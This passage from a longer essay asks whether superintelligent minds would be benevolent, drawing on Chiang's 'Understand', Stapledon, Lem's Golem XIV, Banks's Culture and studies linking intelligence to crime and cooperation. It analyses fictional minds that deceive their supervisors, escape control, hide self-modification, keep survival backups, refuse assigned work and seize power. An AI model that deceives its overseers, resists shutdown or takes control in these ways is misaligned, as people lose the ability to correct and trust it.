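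A story like this can help readers imagine a combination of mind and motive. It can also expose an assumption. For example, a reader who has always pictured geniuses as kind may notice that a character's brilliance doesn't require kindness. Chiang looks for ideas that work this way. In the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, he says that when an idea keeps coming back to him, he asks whether it might illuminate an interesting philosophical question. In Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas* (2024), he says he usually starts a story from "the big question".

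We can imagine things that are impossible. A novel could follow a mathematician who discovers the largest prime number, and readers might enjoy it even though Euclid proved that there isn't one. The author also chooses how everything turns out. According to the informal essay *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand*, the superintelligent minds in Greg Egan's story "Eugene" all arrive at the same overriding wish, never to have existed. The two men in Chiang's "Understand" disagree about what intelligence is for. Both plots work as fiction, so neither is evidence about whether the goals of real minds would converge.

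Writers also can't show the thoughts of a mind much cleverer than their own. In the episode *Ted Chiang's Understand*, a host of the podcast *Do You Even Lit?* says that an author who tries is "always bluffing to some extent". Chiang's narrator writes a poem that he compares to *Finnegans Wake* multiplied by Ezra Pound's *Cantos*, but we never read a line of it. Likewise, if a superintelligence could discover a decisive reason to care about people, or not to, Chiang could report the discovery but couldn't give us the reason.

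### What Leon Greco wants

Leon Greco, a freelance designer in Boston, nearly drowns under ice and suffers severe brain damage. A new drug, hormone K, regrows his neurons, and his doctors find that his memory and intelligence have improved enormously. He joins a study and receives more of the drug. According to SuperSummary's plot summary of *Stories of Your Life and Others*, he then breaks into a government database and learns that the patients with the worst damage gain the most. When a CIA psychologist starts testing him, Greco leaves the study so that the agency can't use him. He robs a courier van to get a fourth dose and disappears to New York.

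The hosts of Do You Even Lit? were struck by how closely the story anticipates later fears about AI. Greco deceives the people who are supposed to supervise him, escapes, makes money on the stock market and acquires more of the drug that makes him intelligent. He illustrates instrumental convergence well because he does all this without wanting power, money or revenge. The hosts also note that, unlike the AI people usually imagine, which redesigns itself, Greco makes his leaps in intelligence by taking the drug. One host compares him to an AI that leaves its algorithm alone and puts all its resources into more data and computing power.

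Greco says he wants to find and understand patterns more than he has ever wanted anything. He finds existing languages too limited, so he designs his own, in which every equation will have an equivalent in words. After the fourth dose, he can observe his own mind at work: "I see myself thinking, and I see the equations that describe my thinking". He hopes eventually to understand how consciousness relates to the rest of the universe.

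He shows little concern for other people. Early on, he finds he can chat with an old friend while working on a design, and neither holds his interest. He uncovers government secrets but treats them only as tools. When the CIA falsely accuses his former girlfriend of helping him escape, he blackmails the agency's director. He may still care about her, or he may only want the agency to leave him alone.

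Greco is therefore close to the curious mind that Elon Musk recommends, except that people are among the things he finds least interesting. He does them little deliberate harm, but *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* points out that his search for beautiful knowledge threatens the whole planet. He concludes that a human brain can't support the complete self-knowledge he wants, and that he will need computers linked to his mind. Nobody knows how to build these, so he plans to release "explosive theoretical and technical breakthroughs" until the world's industries can make them, and everyone else would have to live through the upheaval.

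### The meeting with Reynolds

One day, five of Greco's stocks fall at the same time, and the companies' initials are an anagram of his name. The message is from a man called Reynolds, who began taking hormone K about two weeks before Greco did. Greco goes to meet him in Philadelphia. The two men understand each other so well that Reynolds can convey a revolutionary idea in sociology in five words. Greco answers in seven, using four to explain how his version differs and three to state a consequence of the difference.

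Reynolds wants to save the world. He plans to raise the intelligence of a few helpers and deal with any who become a threat. He sees intelligence as a means and already has enough of it, while Greco pursues it for its own sake and could never have enough. Each man's plan also endangers the other's. Greco's inventions would disrupt the world Reynolds is trying to repair, and Greco would need Reynolds's permission in a world Reynolds directed. They agree to share what they have discovered, accept that further talk is useless, and begin to fight.

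Greco tries to burst the blood vessels in Reynolds's brain by influencing his body through his senses. Reynolds notices and stabilises himself within a second. Greco has hidden a second attack behind the first, aimed at Reynolds's concentration, but it also fails. Reynolds then reveals that he has a command that can make a mind destroy itself, which Greco had thought was a myth. Greco quickly builds a simulation of his own consciousness to receive whatever Reynolds says next, so that he can examine it safely.

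Reynolds says, "Understand." The word is harmless in itself, but it prompts Greco to connect a series of perceptions, each also harmless, that Reynolds has already planted in his memory. Greco's mind dissolves as he grasps the pattern, so he is killed by his ability to see patterns, which he valued above everything else. SuperSummary points out that his defence could protect him only from what was still to come, and the perceptions were already in his memory.

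### A bargain they could have struck

Greco's and Reynolds's goals aren't opposites, though their fight seems inevitable when one reads the story. Greco doesn't want people to suffer, and Reynolds doesn't object to knowledge. Suppose each man gives a score of 100 to his plan succeeding completely and 0 to his own death. With his head start, Reynolds might have a 70% chance of winning a fight, which makes fighting worth 70 to him and 30 to Greco. Suppose Greco then offers to release his inventions slowly, over a century, so that people can adjust. That might be worth 80 to Reynolds and 60 to Greco, so both would prefer it to fighting.

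The difficulty is that Greco might not keep his promise. Once he had his computers, Reynolds could no longer stop him. If $p$ is the chance that Greco keeps the bargain, and a broken bargain is worth nothing to Reynolds, then Reynolds should accept only if:

$$80p > 70, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.875$$

A mind that can rewrite its own goals can avoid a conflict by changing what it cares about, as the paperclip maximiser did when it made itself care about its programmers. Greco describes his new way of thinking as "self-editing", and he could perhaps have made himself care about ordinary people, which would have removed most of Reynolds's reason to kill him. But Reynolds would have needed to know that the change was real, and Greco had fooled people about his own mind before. While on the run, he made a pointless boast about hacking a government computer so that the CIA would think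 him vain. Neither man offers to change. A treaty would have made a much duller ending, which is a reason not to treat the fight as a prediction about superintelligent rivals.

### Where the two goals came from

The simplest reading is that the drug made both men better at getting what they wanted without changing what they wanted, as the orthogonality thesis allows. Greco's past gives this reading some support. At college his ideas about education clashed with his professors', and he wanted to read more than he had time for. *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* concludes that hormone K increases his arrogance and gives him better grounds for it, but doesn't create it.

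That can't be the whole explanation, because Greco does change. Before the accident he had friends and ordinary pleasures as well as a love of learning, and by the end almost only the love of learning is left. He has emotions that no ordinary person feels, and his old loves and sorrows now seem to him like childhood infatuations. So his final goal was probably there from the beginning, but it used to compete with others. This fits the obliqueness thesis better than the idea that intelligence and goals never affect each other.

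Greco's circumstances may have shaped how he turned out as much as the drug did. Almost nobody can keep up with him, and he has a practical reason to avoid everyone because the CIA is pursuing him. He regrets that the people around him limit his development, and that he spends so little time with them.

Chiang says little about Reynolds's life before the drug, so we can't tell whether he was always kind or became kind as he grew more intelligent. A moral realist could argue that Reynolds had two more weeks to think than Greco, who would eventually have agreed with him, and the story doesn't rule this out. But Greco understands Reynolds's outlook very well and isn't moved by it. If such a man is possible, a mind can have a superhuman understanding of someone else's moral view without adopting it.

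Chiang's needs as a writer explain much of what his characters want. In his notes to the story, he traces it to a college roommate who was reading Jean-Paul Sartre's *Nausea*, whose hero finds everything meaningless. The roommate wondered what it would be like to find meaning and order in everything. Chiang also wanted to explore the point at which better memory and faster pattern recognition become a different kind of thinking. A hero who loved patterns suited both purposes, and the plot required an opponent who wanted something else.

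### Whether Reynolds is safe

Reynolds apparently cares about other people for their own sake, so his intelligence serves a good end if the standard is regard for others. But he kills the only person in the world who can understand him, plans to direct everyone else's affairs without asking them, and is prepared to turn on his own helpers. SuperSummary observes that his concern for the world as a whole has stopped him caring about individuals, whom he sees as necessary sacrifices.

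One can defend the killing. If Greco's inventions might have caused wars or famines, Reynolds was protecting billions of people from a man he had no other way to stop. A police officer may shoot someone for a similar reason, but has to explain the shooting afterwards to people who can check the facts and punish a lie, whereas no one on Earth could check Reynolds's reasoning.

The story's main assurance that Reynolds can be trusted comes from Greco, who says ordinary people might take Reynolds for a tyrant, but only because they would mistake him for one of themselves. "His judgement is optimal in questions of their affairs", he says, and greed and ambition don't apply to an enhanced mind. This praise is impressive because it comes from a man Reynolds is about to kill. But Greco has never cared what ordinary people want, so he is a poor judge of whether they would mind someone else running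 their lives. He also assumes that their affairs have a best solution, and that having a say in it isn't part of what makes it best.

Believing that such minds are beyond us makes it easier to excuse them. *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* suggests that current ethics may be unable to assess either man. We may well be unable to follow their reasoning, but we could still judge what life would be like in the world they made. The physicist David Deutsch, whom *Do You Even Lit?* discusses, would also question how far beyond us they are. He thinks people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. If he is right, Reynolds could have explained his plan and asked people to agree to it. That would have taken years, and he could reasonably have worried about how many would die in the meantime, but it would have given people a chance to refuse.

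### John Wainwright and Charlie Gordon

More than fifty years before Chiang, the English novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon wrote about a superior being who rejects ordinary morality. The hero of *Odd John* (1935) is John Wainwright, a doctor's son born after an eleven-month pregnancy (Ewing, 2023, *Odd John by Olaf Stapledon*). As a boy, John takes up burglary, and he kills a policeman who catches him because an arrest would ruin his plans. He later finds others like himself and starts a colony with them on a remote island. They kill survivors of a shipwreck to keep the colony secret, and they induce the inhabitants to die to have the island to themselves.

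Kratz (2019), in *Odd John by Olaf Stapledon*, describes the purpose of John's colony as spiritual perfection. When the world's powers discover the island and prepare to invade, the colonists destroy themselves rather than go to war. They have high ideals and are willing to die for them. But they think of other people roughly as most people think of animals, so until then their ideals do little for anyone who gets in their way.

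John argues that a higher kind of being is not bound by rules made for a lower kind. Some rules do depend on what a being is like. A man who can read minds, for instance, doesn't need a rule telling him to ask before assuming that someone agrees. But the wrong done to the policeman depends on what the policeman had to lose, which was the same however intelligent his killer was.

Charlie Gordon, the hero of Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959, expanded into a novel in 1966), also comes to look down on people, but he notices it. Charlie has a mild intellectual disability and becomes a genius after an experimental operation, first performed on a mouse called Algernon. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the advantage of starting with such a character is that the higher intelligence isn't hopelessly out of our reach. Charlie passes through our level on his way up, so we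 can judge much of his progress.

Reactor's *The Rat Race* (2024) describes a scene in which Charlie humiliates the scientists who treated him. The head of the project is explaining a theory when Charlie asks about research published days earlier in an Indian journal. None of the scientists has read it, since nobody has translated it into English, and Charlie decides they are frauds. He is right about the research but treats them with the contempt people once showed him. Reactor calls this an attempt to assert dominance in the name of truth.

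In another scene, a young dishwasher drops a tray and the restaurant's customers make fun of him. Charlie laughs too, then realises that the boy has a disability like the one he used to have, and angrily tells everyone to leave him alone. Charlie's intelligence helps him see the likeness, but he cares about it because he remembers being laughed at. Greco has recovered from severe brain damage with a drug that other patients are also taking, but he looks at their records only to find out how much more intelligent he might become.

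Later in the novel, Charlie tells the head of the project that intelligence "without the ability to give and receive affection" leads to mental and moral breakdown. He has found that the search for knowledge can drive out the search for love, and he knows this has happened to him, but knowing it doesn't cure him. When the effects of the operation wear off, he loses his brilliance and much of his bitterness. His last request is for someone to put flowers on the mouse's grave. Keyes thus shows Charlie having intelligence and kindness each without the other, although another writer could have let him keep his genius and learn to love people as well.

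### Chiang on the companies that imagine superintelligence

Twenty-six years after "Understand", Chiang asked in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) why people in the technology industry imagine superintelligence as they do. He discusses Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries, keeps improving itself and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang observes that every technology start-up would like to do what this AI does, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly. He argues that Silicon Valley's capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*, 2017).

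Chiang thinks the strawberry picker lacks insight, meaning the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. Most adults can do this, he says, but corporations can't, and he finds it odd that a machine cleverer than any human couldn't. Müller and Cannon later made much the same objection to the paperclip maximiser. It is strange that someone with this view created Greco, whose extraordinary insight into his own mind doesn't lead him to question his main goal. If he did ask whether his search for patterns was a good idea, he would judge it by his love of patterns and carry on.

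Häggström (2018), in *Two excellent contemporary writers*, calls Chiang's "Understand" probably the best account he has read of what becoming superintelligent might be like. But he criticizes Chiang's essay for inferring from the likeness between AI and capitalism that only capitalism is a real danger, which he says doesn't follow. Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, makes the same criticism by comparing AI to fusion power plants. They would resemble stars in important ways, but he says it would be silly to conclude that stars are the real fusion power plants and that nobody will ever build one.

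Alexander and Häggström are right that a fear can be justified whatever made people think of it. The likeness might even make the danger greater, since companies that mainly pursue growth could build machines that do the same. Chiang would probably agree with part of this. According to Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he later said on Klein's podcast that most of our fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it.

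Chiang's essay is more convincing as a warning about how we imagine superintelligence. He says the idea is so vague that it could equally describe a kindly genie that solves all our problems or a mathematician who spends all its time proving theorems we can't understand. Reynolds is rather like the genie and Greco like the mathematician, and "Understand" gives us reasons to fear both. The warning also applies to the character of Greco. *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* suggests that many of Chiang's readers will recognise in him their own experience of being the cleverest child in the room. It would not be surprising if such people imagined a superintelligence with a love of learning and few friends.

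## What do stories about machines and engineered minds say?

Greco and Reynolds already wanted things before hormone K made them superintelligent. A built mind has no wants until its makers or its history give it some, so a writer who invents one has to decide where its wants come from. In four well-known works, these wants seem to come from discovery, old instincts, nowhere, and the makers, respectively.

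### The Great Brains

Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) is an imaginary history of the next two billion years, in which one human species follows another. The chapter "Man Remakes Himself" (Standard Ebooks edition) describes how the third species breeds a mind of pure intellect. After centuries of failures, its scientists grow a human brain through the pigeonholes of a concrete turret forty feet across, with an electric pump for a heart and a pair of enormous hands. This first Great Brain has no instincts except curiosity and a love of making things. He can't feel affection, and he responds to his servants' devotion with only cold approval.

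In about sixty years, the engineered brain learns everything his makers can teach him. Later he starts solving their social problems because he enjoys it, and they let him rule them. He rules competently because he wants healthy and harmonious servants, and he manages their feelings as a good trainer manages animals. After three thousand years, he has ten thousand more brains built to help with his research.

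The arrangement lasts until the research slows. The Brains then decide to multiply themselves a thousandfold, make their servants work harder, and slaughter every animal they have no use for. The servants rebel and cut off supplies. The Brains respond by breeding a race of remote-controlled slaves, who kill everyone else apart from a few specimens kept in cages. The Brains seek knowledge throughout, and they look after people while healthy servants are the best means to it, then stop when they find another.

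The Brains spend thousands of years torturing the specimens to learn how to make a better kind of brain. The experiments fail, but they notice that their captives see the value of love, art and one another as clearly as the Brains see the value of knowledge. They conclude that their own insight into values is defective, and since they have plenty of intellect, they attribute this to having too little body and too little of the lower brain. They can't repair the defect in themselves, so they design a new species, the Fifth Men, with a natural capacity for love.

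The first Great Brain solved the problem of good and evil, "to his own satisfaction at least", thousands of years before the Brains found that they had missed most of it. A moral realist could read the later discovery as superintelligent minds finally learning what is good. But if a real superintelligence announced that it had settled ethics, we would have to ask what kinds of experience it had been able to draw on.

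The discovery doesn't change what the Brains want, either. They work out that love matters, but they don't come to love anyone. They make the Fifth Men because they expect them to reach knowledge that the Brains can't. Stapledon compares the Brains to a blind race that studies physics and invents eyes. The Brains fail to understand their creations, try to tyrannise them, and die in the war that follows.

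### The Krell

In the film *Forbidden Planet* (1956), the danger comes from the kind of instincts that the Great Brains lack. A spaceship crew searches a distant planet for an expedition that vanished twenty years earlier and finds one survivor, a scholar called Morbius. He studies the Krell, a people who lived there until 200,000 years ago. He says they were a million years ahead of humanity in ethics as well as technology, and had abolished crime and injustice. They all died in a single night, just as they finished their greatest project.

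The project was a machine, twenty miles on each side, that still runs underground. It let any of the Krell create whatever they wanted, anywhere on the planet, by thinking of it. But it also carried out wishes they didn't know they had. When they fell asleep, it gave each of them the power to destroy whoever they secretly hated. The ship's doctor, who works this out, calls the results "monsters from the id", using Sigmund Freud's term for the most primitive part of the mind.

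The same thing has happened to Morbius. A device the Krell used to train their children permanently doubled his intellectual capacity but did not make him less possessive, and the great machine now obeys him too. When the other members of his expedition voted to go home, an invisible creature killed them. It comes back when his daughter falls in love with the ship's commander. Morbius doesn't know that he is sending it.

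If Morbius is right about the Krell, they wanted good things when awake, and for a very long time they acted on those wants. Their mistake was to build a machine that carried out passing wishes as if they were decisions. Most people occasionally dream of something terrible but do no harm, because they wake up before they can act.

Invented figures show how hard it would be to make such a machine safe by improving its users. Suppose a million Krell are connected to it, and each has only one murderous dream in ten million nights. If $p$ is the chance of such a dream on any one night, $N$ the number of Krell and $t$ the number of nights, the chance of at least one is:

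$$1 - (1 - p)^{Nt} = 1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{30{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.95 \quad \text{for } t = 30$$

Even in a population of near-saints, there would probably be a killing within a month. As a mind grows more powerful, its rare and fleeting wishes matter more, so being good on average is no longer enough.

Morbius does better as an engineer than the Krell did. He built the robot Robby so that it can't harm a human being, and it freezes if someone orders it to harm one. At the end of the film, Morbius tells Robby to kill the creature, but Robby can't, because it understands that the creature is part of Morbius.

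### Golem XIV and Honest Annie

Unlike Morbius, who doesn't know what is in his own mind, the computer Golem XIV tells its audience that nothing in it is hidden from itself. In *Imaginary Magnitude*, Stanisław Lem presents the computer as the author of a book of lectures, with a foreword by an admiring scientist and an introduction by a retired general.

In the story's version of the 2020s, the Pentagon has computers that can rewrite themselves, and it wants a strategist that can outthink any enemy. Its engineers deliberately build in obedience and the national interest instead of teaching the computers ethics the way people learn it. They hope these built-in values will work like the urges evolution gave us, which nobody can will away. A professor warns that such a machine may come to question every principle its makers instilled and find a way around any it can't openly defy. Officials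 ridicule him, and an earlier computer passes all its tests of moral stability.

Then the machines lose interest in war. Golem XII refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence. Golem XIV announces that it cares about neither the Pentagon's doctrine nor America's position in the world, and threats to dismantle it make no difference. A third computer tells a congressional committee that geopolitics is nothing compared with the question of what exists, and that the best guarantee of peace is for everyone to disarm. The machines compute with light, and the foreword says the government has spent $276 billion on "a set of luminal philosophers".

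After the Pentagon hands Golem XIV over to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the machine argues in its first lecture there that people overrate intelligence. Animals inherit instructions for nearly everything they do, it says, but our ancestors lost many of theirs, and intelligence was a makeshift replacement. Intelligence left them with more freedom than they could handle, so they invented cultures to tell them how to live. They credited the rules to gods and spirits, because rules lose much of their authority when people recognise them as their own invention.

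Golem is just as unimpressed by evolution. In its view, evolution is not directed toward progress, and bodies are only a way to pass on the genetic code. Golem considers an alga better engineered than an eagle because the alga lives directly on sunlight, while the eagle lives on mice.

In a later lecture, Golem applies this to love. It quotes St Paul, who wrote to the Corinthians that someone who understands all mysteries but has no love is nothing. Golem agrees that it has no love, and adds that it doesn't want any. It regards love as one of the controls by which evolution restrains creatures that are becoming intelligent. This argument has the same weakness as Nick Land's argument about final goals, because where love came from doesn't settle what it is worth now. On Lem.pl, Lem says he shares many of Golem's views about the accidental origin of human beings, but not the view that our emotions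 are redundant.

Golem says that it grants people's wishes up to the point where they would do harm, and some of its listeners take this as a sign of hidden kindness. Golem answers that evolution was cruel without being anyone, so there could also be good will with nobody behind it. But we call evolution cruel because of its effects, while good will normally means wanting someone else to do well. A thermostat keeps a family warm without wanting them to be warm. Golem generally treats people considerately, but the lectures leave open whether it does so for their sake.

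Golem also claims that a thinking machine like itself wouldn't resist if people tried to smash it. It argues that animals had a survival instinct long before they had intelligence, so a mind can be intelligent without having that instinct. That may be true, but a mind that wants to go on learning still has a practical reason to survive. Golem admits that when it first rebuilt itself, it kept a rescue program meant to revive it if the attempt failed. It also hid the rebuilding from its makers, which the general complains about in his introduction. The scientists around Golem reply that trying to enslave it was much worse.

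The most powerful of the computers, Honest Annie, stopped answering people after nine months of education. Golem's explanation is that a growing mind meets a series of barriers, which Golem calls zones of silence. A mind can cross one only by reorganising itself, and can't know in advance whether it will get through. Golem thinks Annie is one crossing ahead of it, and expects to follow her. As the gap between two minds grows, the higher one can't explain anything important to the lower one without simplifying it until it means nothing, so it prefers to stay silent. Golem gets little more out of Annie than people do. The silence isn't entirely the machines' doing. *To Hear the Other*, an essay on the story, describes Golem's failure to make itself understood and points out that its lecture halls gradually empty.

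This makes a silent machine very hard to interpret. Engineers rejected Golem XIII at the factory for a defect they called schizophrenic. According to Golem XIV, Golem XIII had reached a higher level of intelligence than its own, then got stuck and fell apart. From the outside, a mind that has outgrown conversation looks the same as one that has broken down or is quietly making plans. Annie's builders couldn't tell which they had, and the first thing anyone suspected was sabotage.

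### The Culture's Minds

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined superintelligent machines that stay and help. His Culture is a rich, peaceful civilisation spread across the galaxy. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks says it began about nine thousand years ago as a loose alliance of ships and space habitats, which needed one another's support to stay independent of states and companies. Artificial intelligences of almost unlimited power, called Minds, govern the places where its people live, according to The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*. In *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, Fetlińska says the machines are the protagonists of the novel *Excession* (1996) and the human characters are secondary.

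The Minds look after people, though in *Excession* their favourite pastime is exploring imaginary universes with different laws of physics, which they enjoy far more than anything in the real one. *Look to Windward* (2000) offers a reason why they bother with people. Civilisations have tried to build "perfect" minds, with no trace of their makers' outlook, but these always Sublime at once, leaving the material universe for another kind of existence. The Minds that stay have kept something of the people who made them.

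That inheritance makes them kind, but it doesn't stop them from making terrible mistakes. In *Look to Windward*, the Culture interferes in another species' politics to end its caste system, and sets off a civil war that kills billions. In *Excession*, some Minds secretly lure a cruel species, the Affront, into starting a war so that the Culture will have an excuse to stop the Affront's cruelty. The Minds involved care about others and are very confident in their own plans, and they could defend both schemes by pointing to the suffering they hoped to end.

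The Culture's people were also lucky to have the ancestors they did. If a Mind keeps its makers' outlook, one built by the Affront would presumably share their cruelty, and would be just as intelligent as the Culture's Minds.

### What the four stories assume

Stapledon and *Forbidden Planet* take opposite views of instinct. Stapledon assumes that the captives are right to value love and that the Brains are missing something real. A Brain could answer that love is only another craving evolution gave these creatures, like a taste for sugar. The Brains separate their captives' fundamental desires from accidental ones that clear thinking would dismiss, but Stapledon doesn't explain how. The film assumes that buried wishes stay the same however much a people learns. It doesn't explain why the Krell, who had cured insanity, never thought to study their own dreams.

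Both could be partly right, since our instincts include tenderness as well as jealousy. The Brains try to allow for this when they design the Fifth Men, giving them anger, fear and sexual passion as well as affection, but ensuring that none of these can become uncontrollable. Such a limit might have saved the Krell. Someone also had to make that decision for the new species, and the Brains made it without ever having felt the emotions involved.

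Lem's assumption is easiest to see by comparing Golem with the Great Brains, because they have almost the same motive. The admiring scientist says that curiosity is the only trait Golem shares with us. Yet the Brains conquer a planet while Golem prepares to leave, because research needs different things in the two stories. When the Brains get stuck, they want more brains, and therefore more food and labour, whereas Golem reorganises itself.

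A mock encyclopedia elsewhere in Lem's book suggests that reorganising wouldn't always be enough, and Lem doesn't argue that it would. In it, Golem has found eighteen levels of language above ours and calculated that there are five more that it lacks the capacity to reach. Some levels might be so high that all the matter in the universe wouldn't be enough to build a machine able to use them. A curious mind that wanted to reach the highest level it could would have a reason to take everything we have.

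Banks assumes that a mind with no bias would leave, but a mind that preferred nothing would have no reason to go anywhere and would presumably sit still until someone switched it off. His perfect minds must want something they expect to find by Subliming, just as Golem wants to understand more than it can at its present level. These minds have a goal that happens not to involve us, and the stories don't say how they got it.

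Minds that leave or fall silent are also no use to whoever paid for them, so their builders will probably try again. In Lem's story, the Pentagon dismantles Golem XII, scraps Golem XIII and keeps ordering new models. A builder who keeps doing this will eventually be left with machines that want to stay, but their reasons could vary widely. The Culture kept the ones that liked people, while the Pentagon was looking for one that would plan its wars.

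## Are more intelligent people better people?

Researchers can test people's intelligence and then see how they behave. On some measures, more intelligent people behave better on average. For example, they commit fewer violent crimes, and they cooperate more when cooperation benefits them in the long run. But someone can have selfish reasons to stay out of prison or keep a partner's trust, so these findings don't show whether more intelligent people care more about others.

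### Crime

Some of the best evidence on violence comes from Sweden, which for decades tested the intelligence of nearly all its young men when they enlisted for compulsory military service. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, matched the scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 with court records up to 2009. The scores ran from 1 to 9, with an average of 5. In a large sample of brothers from this group, men with at least one violent conviction averaged 3.8, compared with 5.2 for men with none.

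A hard childhood could lower a boy's score and also make him more violent. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and the size of the town barely changed the result. Comparing brothers is a tougher test, since they usually grow up in the same home. When Frisell and colleagues compared 119,195 pairs of full brothers, the link between score and conviction shrank by nearly half, from a coefficient of −0.19 to −0.10.

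An example makes these coefficients easier to interpret. In the researchers' model, each point on the test shifts a man's position on a bell curve, and the function $\Phi$ turns that position into a probability. Suppose a man with an average score has a 6% chance of a conviction, which corresponds to a position of −1.555. The chances for an unrelated man who scores two points lower, and for a brother who scores two points lower, are then:

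$$\Phi(-1.555 + 2 \times 0.19) \approx 12\%, \qquad \Phi(-1.555 + 2 \times 0.10) \approx 9\%$$

Part of the drop comes from errors in the test. Brothers tend to have similar true abilities, so luck accounts for a larger share of the difference between their scores than it does for unrelated men. But Frisell and colleagues calculate that a realistic amount of error alone would have lowered the coefficient for full brothers only to between −0.17 and −0.14. They conclude that family background explains some of the link but not most of it. The link was weaker among half-brothers who grew up together (−0.13) than among those who grew up apart (−0.16), which suggests that something about the shared home matters.

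This doesn't prove that intelligence itself prevents violence. Impulsive people may do worse on tests and also get into more fights, and brothers resemble each other in impulsiveness about as much as in intelligence, so comparing brothers does little to remove the influence of impulsiveness. Convictions also leave out people who got away with violence, and Frisell and colleagues think it likely that less intelligent offenders are easier to identify and do worse under interrogation. And the study covers only violence, so it would leave out an executive who hides a fatal defect in a car, though he might do far more harm than a man who starts a bar fight.

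Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, found a similar pattern among Finnish men born in 1987, using nine measures of offending from official records. Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, says the study covered more than 20,000 men. Offending mostly fell steadily as intelligence scores rose, but there were signs that the trend changed among the very lowest and very highest scorers. Extending the trend to a superintelligence would therefore mean starting from the highest scores, where it is least reliable.

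Intelligent people also have more legal ways to get what they want. A well-paid engineer has more to lose from a conviction than an unemployed man, regardless of how much either cares about the people he might harm.

### Cooperation

An experiment can separate foresight from kindness better than court records can. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave students a test of abstract reasoning. Two days later, the students played games for money, grouped with others who had similar scores, but they didn't know how they had been grouped.

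In the main game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 48 points, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another. High-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation later rose to 80–90% in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones.

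A player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 points immediately. If the partner responds by defecting for the rest of the game, the player loses 23 points in each later round. After each round, the game has a 75% chance of continuing, so a pair can expect three more rounds, and the defector gives up 69 points on average to gain 2. Students in the low-scoring groups were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this behavior to a known lapse in which people can state a rule but forget to apply it.

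The high-scoring students don't seem to have been kinder. They were no more likely than the others to say they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. In two other games, where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the high-scoring and lower-scoring groups kept their agreements equally well. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round from 75% to 50%, cooperation was low in the high-scoring groups too, except in one unusual session.

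Some arithmetic explains why a selfish but farsighted player would change his behaviour in this way. Suppose he thinks there is a probability $q$ that his partner will cooperate until someone defects, and that otherwise the partner will always defect. If $\delta$ is the chance of another round, cooperating in the same way earns him more than always defecting when:

$$q\left(\frac{48}{1-\delta} - 50 - \frac{25\,\delta}{1-\delta}\right) > 13\,(1-q)$$

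The expression in large brackets is what he gains by cooperating with a cooperative partner, and 13 is what he loses in the first round if the partner defects. Cooperating is the better bet if $q$ is above about 16% when $\delta$ is 0.75, or above 38% when $\delta$ is 0.5. A player who cooperated out of concern for his partner would have had less reason to stop when the odds got worse.

Players with an agreeable personality, which includes altruism and trust, cooperated more at first, but the effect soon faded. The effect of foresight lasted longer, and it benefited other people. Students in sessions that mixed high and low scorers earned about 3 points more per round than similar students in the low-scoring groups. High scorers punished defection somewhat more consistently, which may have taught their partners to cooperate. They don't appear to have exploited the others, since everyone's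 earnings had become similar by the end.

Some evidence suggests that greater intelligence is associated with more than foresight. Proto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Burks and colleagues in which one player could send money to another, who could send some back. They played only once, so a selfish player had no reason to return anything. Players with higher scores sent more. They also returned more to people who had been generous and less to people who hadn't. This looks like a sense of fairness, although it mainly benefited people who had been generous first.

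Knowing that a partner is less intelligent can make cooperation harder. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that when players learned each other's intelligence scores, higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In one game where the players needed to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, higher scorers tried to force the outcome they liked best. A superintelligence would know that it was more intelligent than every person it dealt with.

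### Professed values

More intelligent people may also differ in what they say they value. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh tested the reasoning of British adults and asked how much they valued care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people with higher scores rated all six moral values as less important. The differences were modest but appeared in two separate samples, with 1,320 people in all.

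GOOD's *A new study found that smarter people tend to care less* points out that the study did not measure behaviour, so its findings don't show that intelligence makes people worse. Zakharin and Bates suggest that people who reason well are more inclined to question their moral intuitions. Someone who can immediately think of exceptions to "people should be loyal to their family" may rate it lower than his brother does, yet visit their mother just as often. The study also can't show whether intelligence causes the lower ratings.

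Another large study, of more than 15,000 Australian adults, suggests the opposite. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that more intelligent participants were more likely to endorse benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and less likely to value security, tradition and conformity. Both results could be true if more intelligent people rate most values lower but rank benevolence nearer the top than other people do.

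*Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* analysed data on 15,874 people in the United Kingdom and found that those with lower general intelligence as children expressed more racism as adults, largely because they were more likely to hold conservative views. If the link comes from the opinions people adopt, it may depend a good deal on which opinions are available in their society.

### People who study ethics

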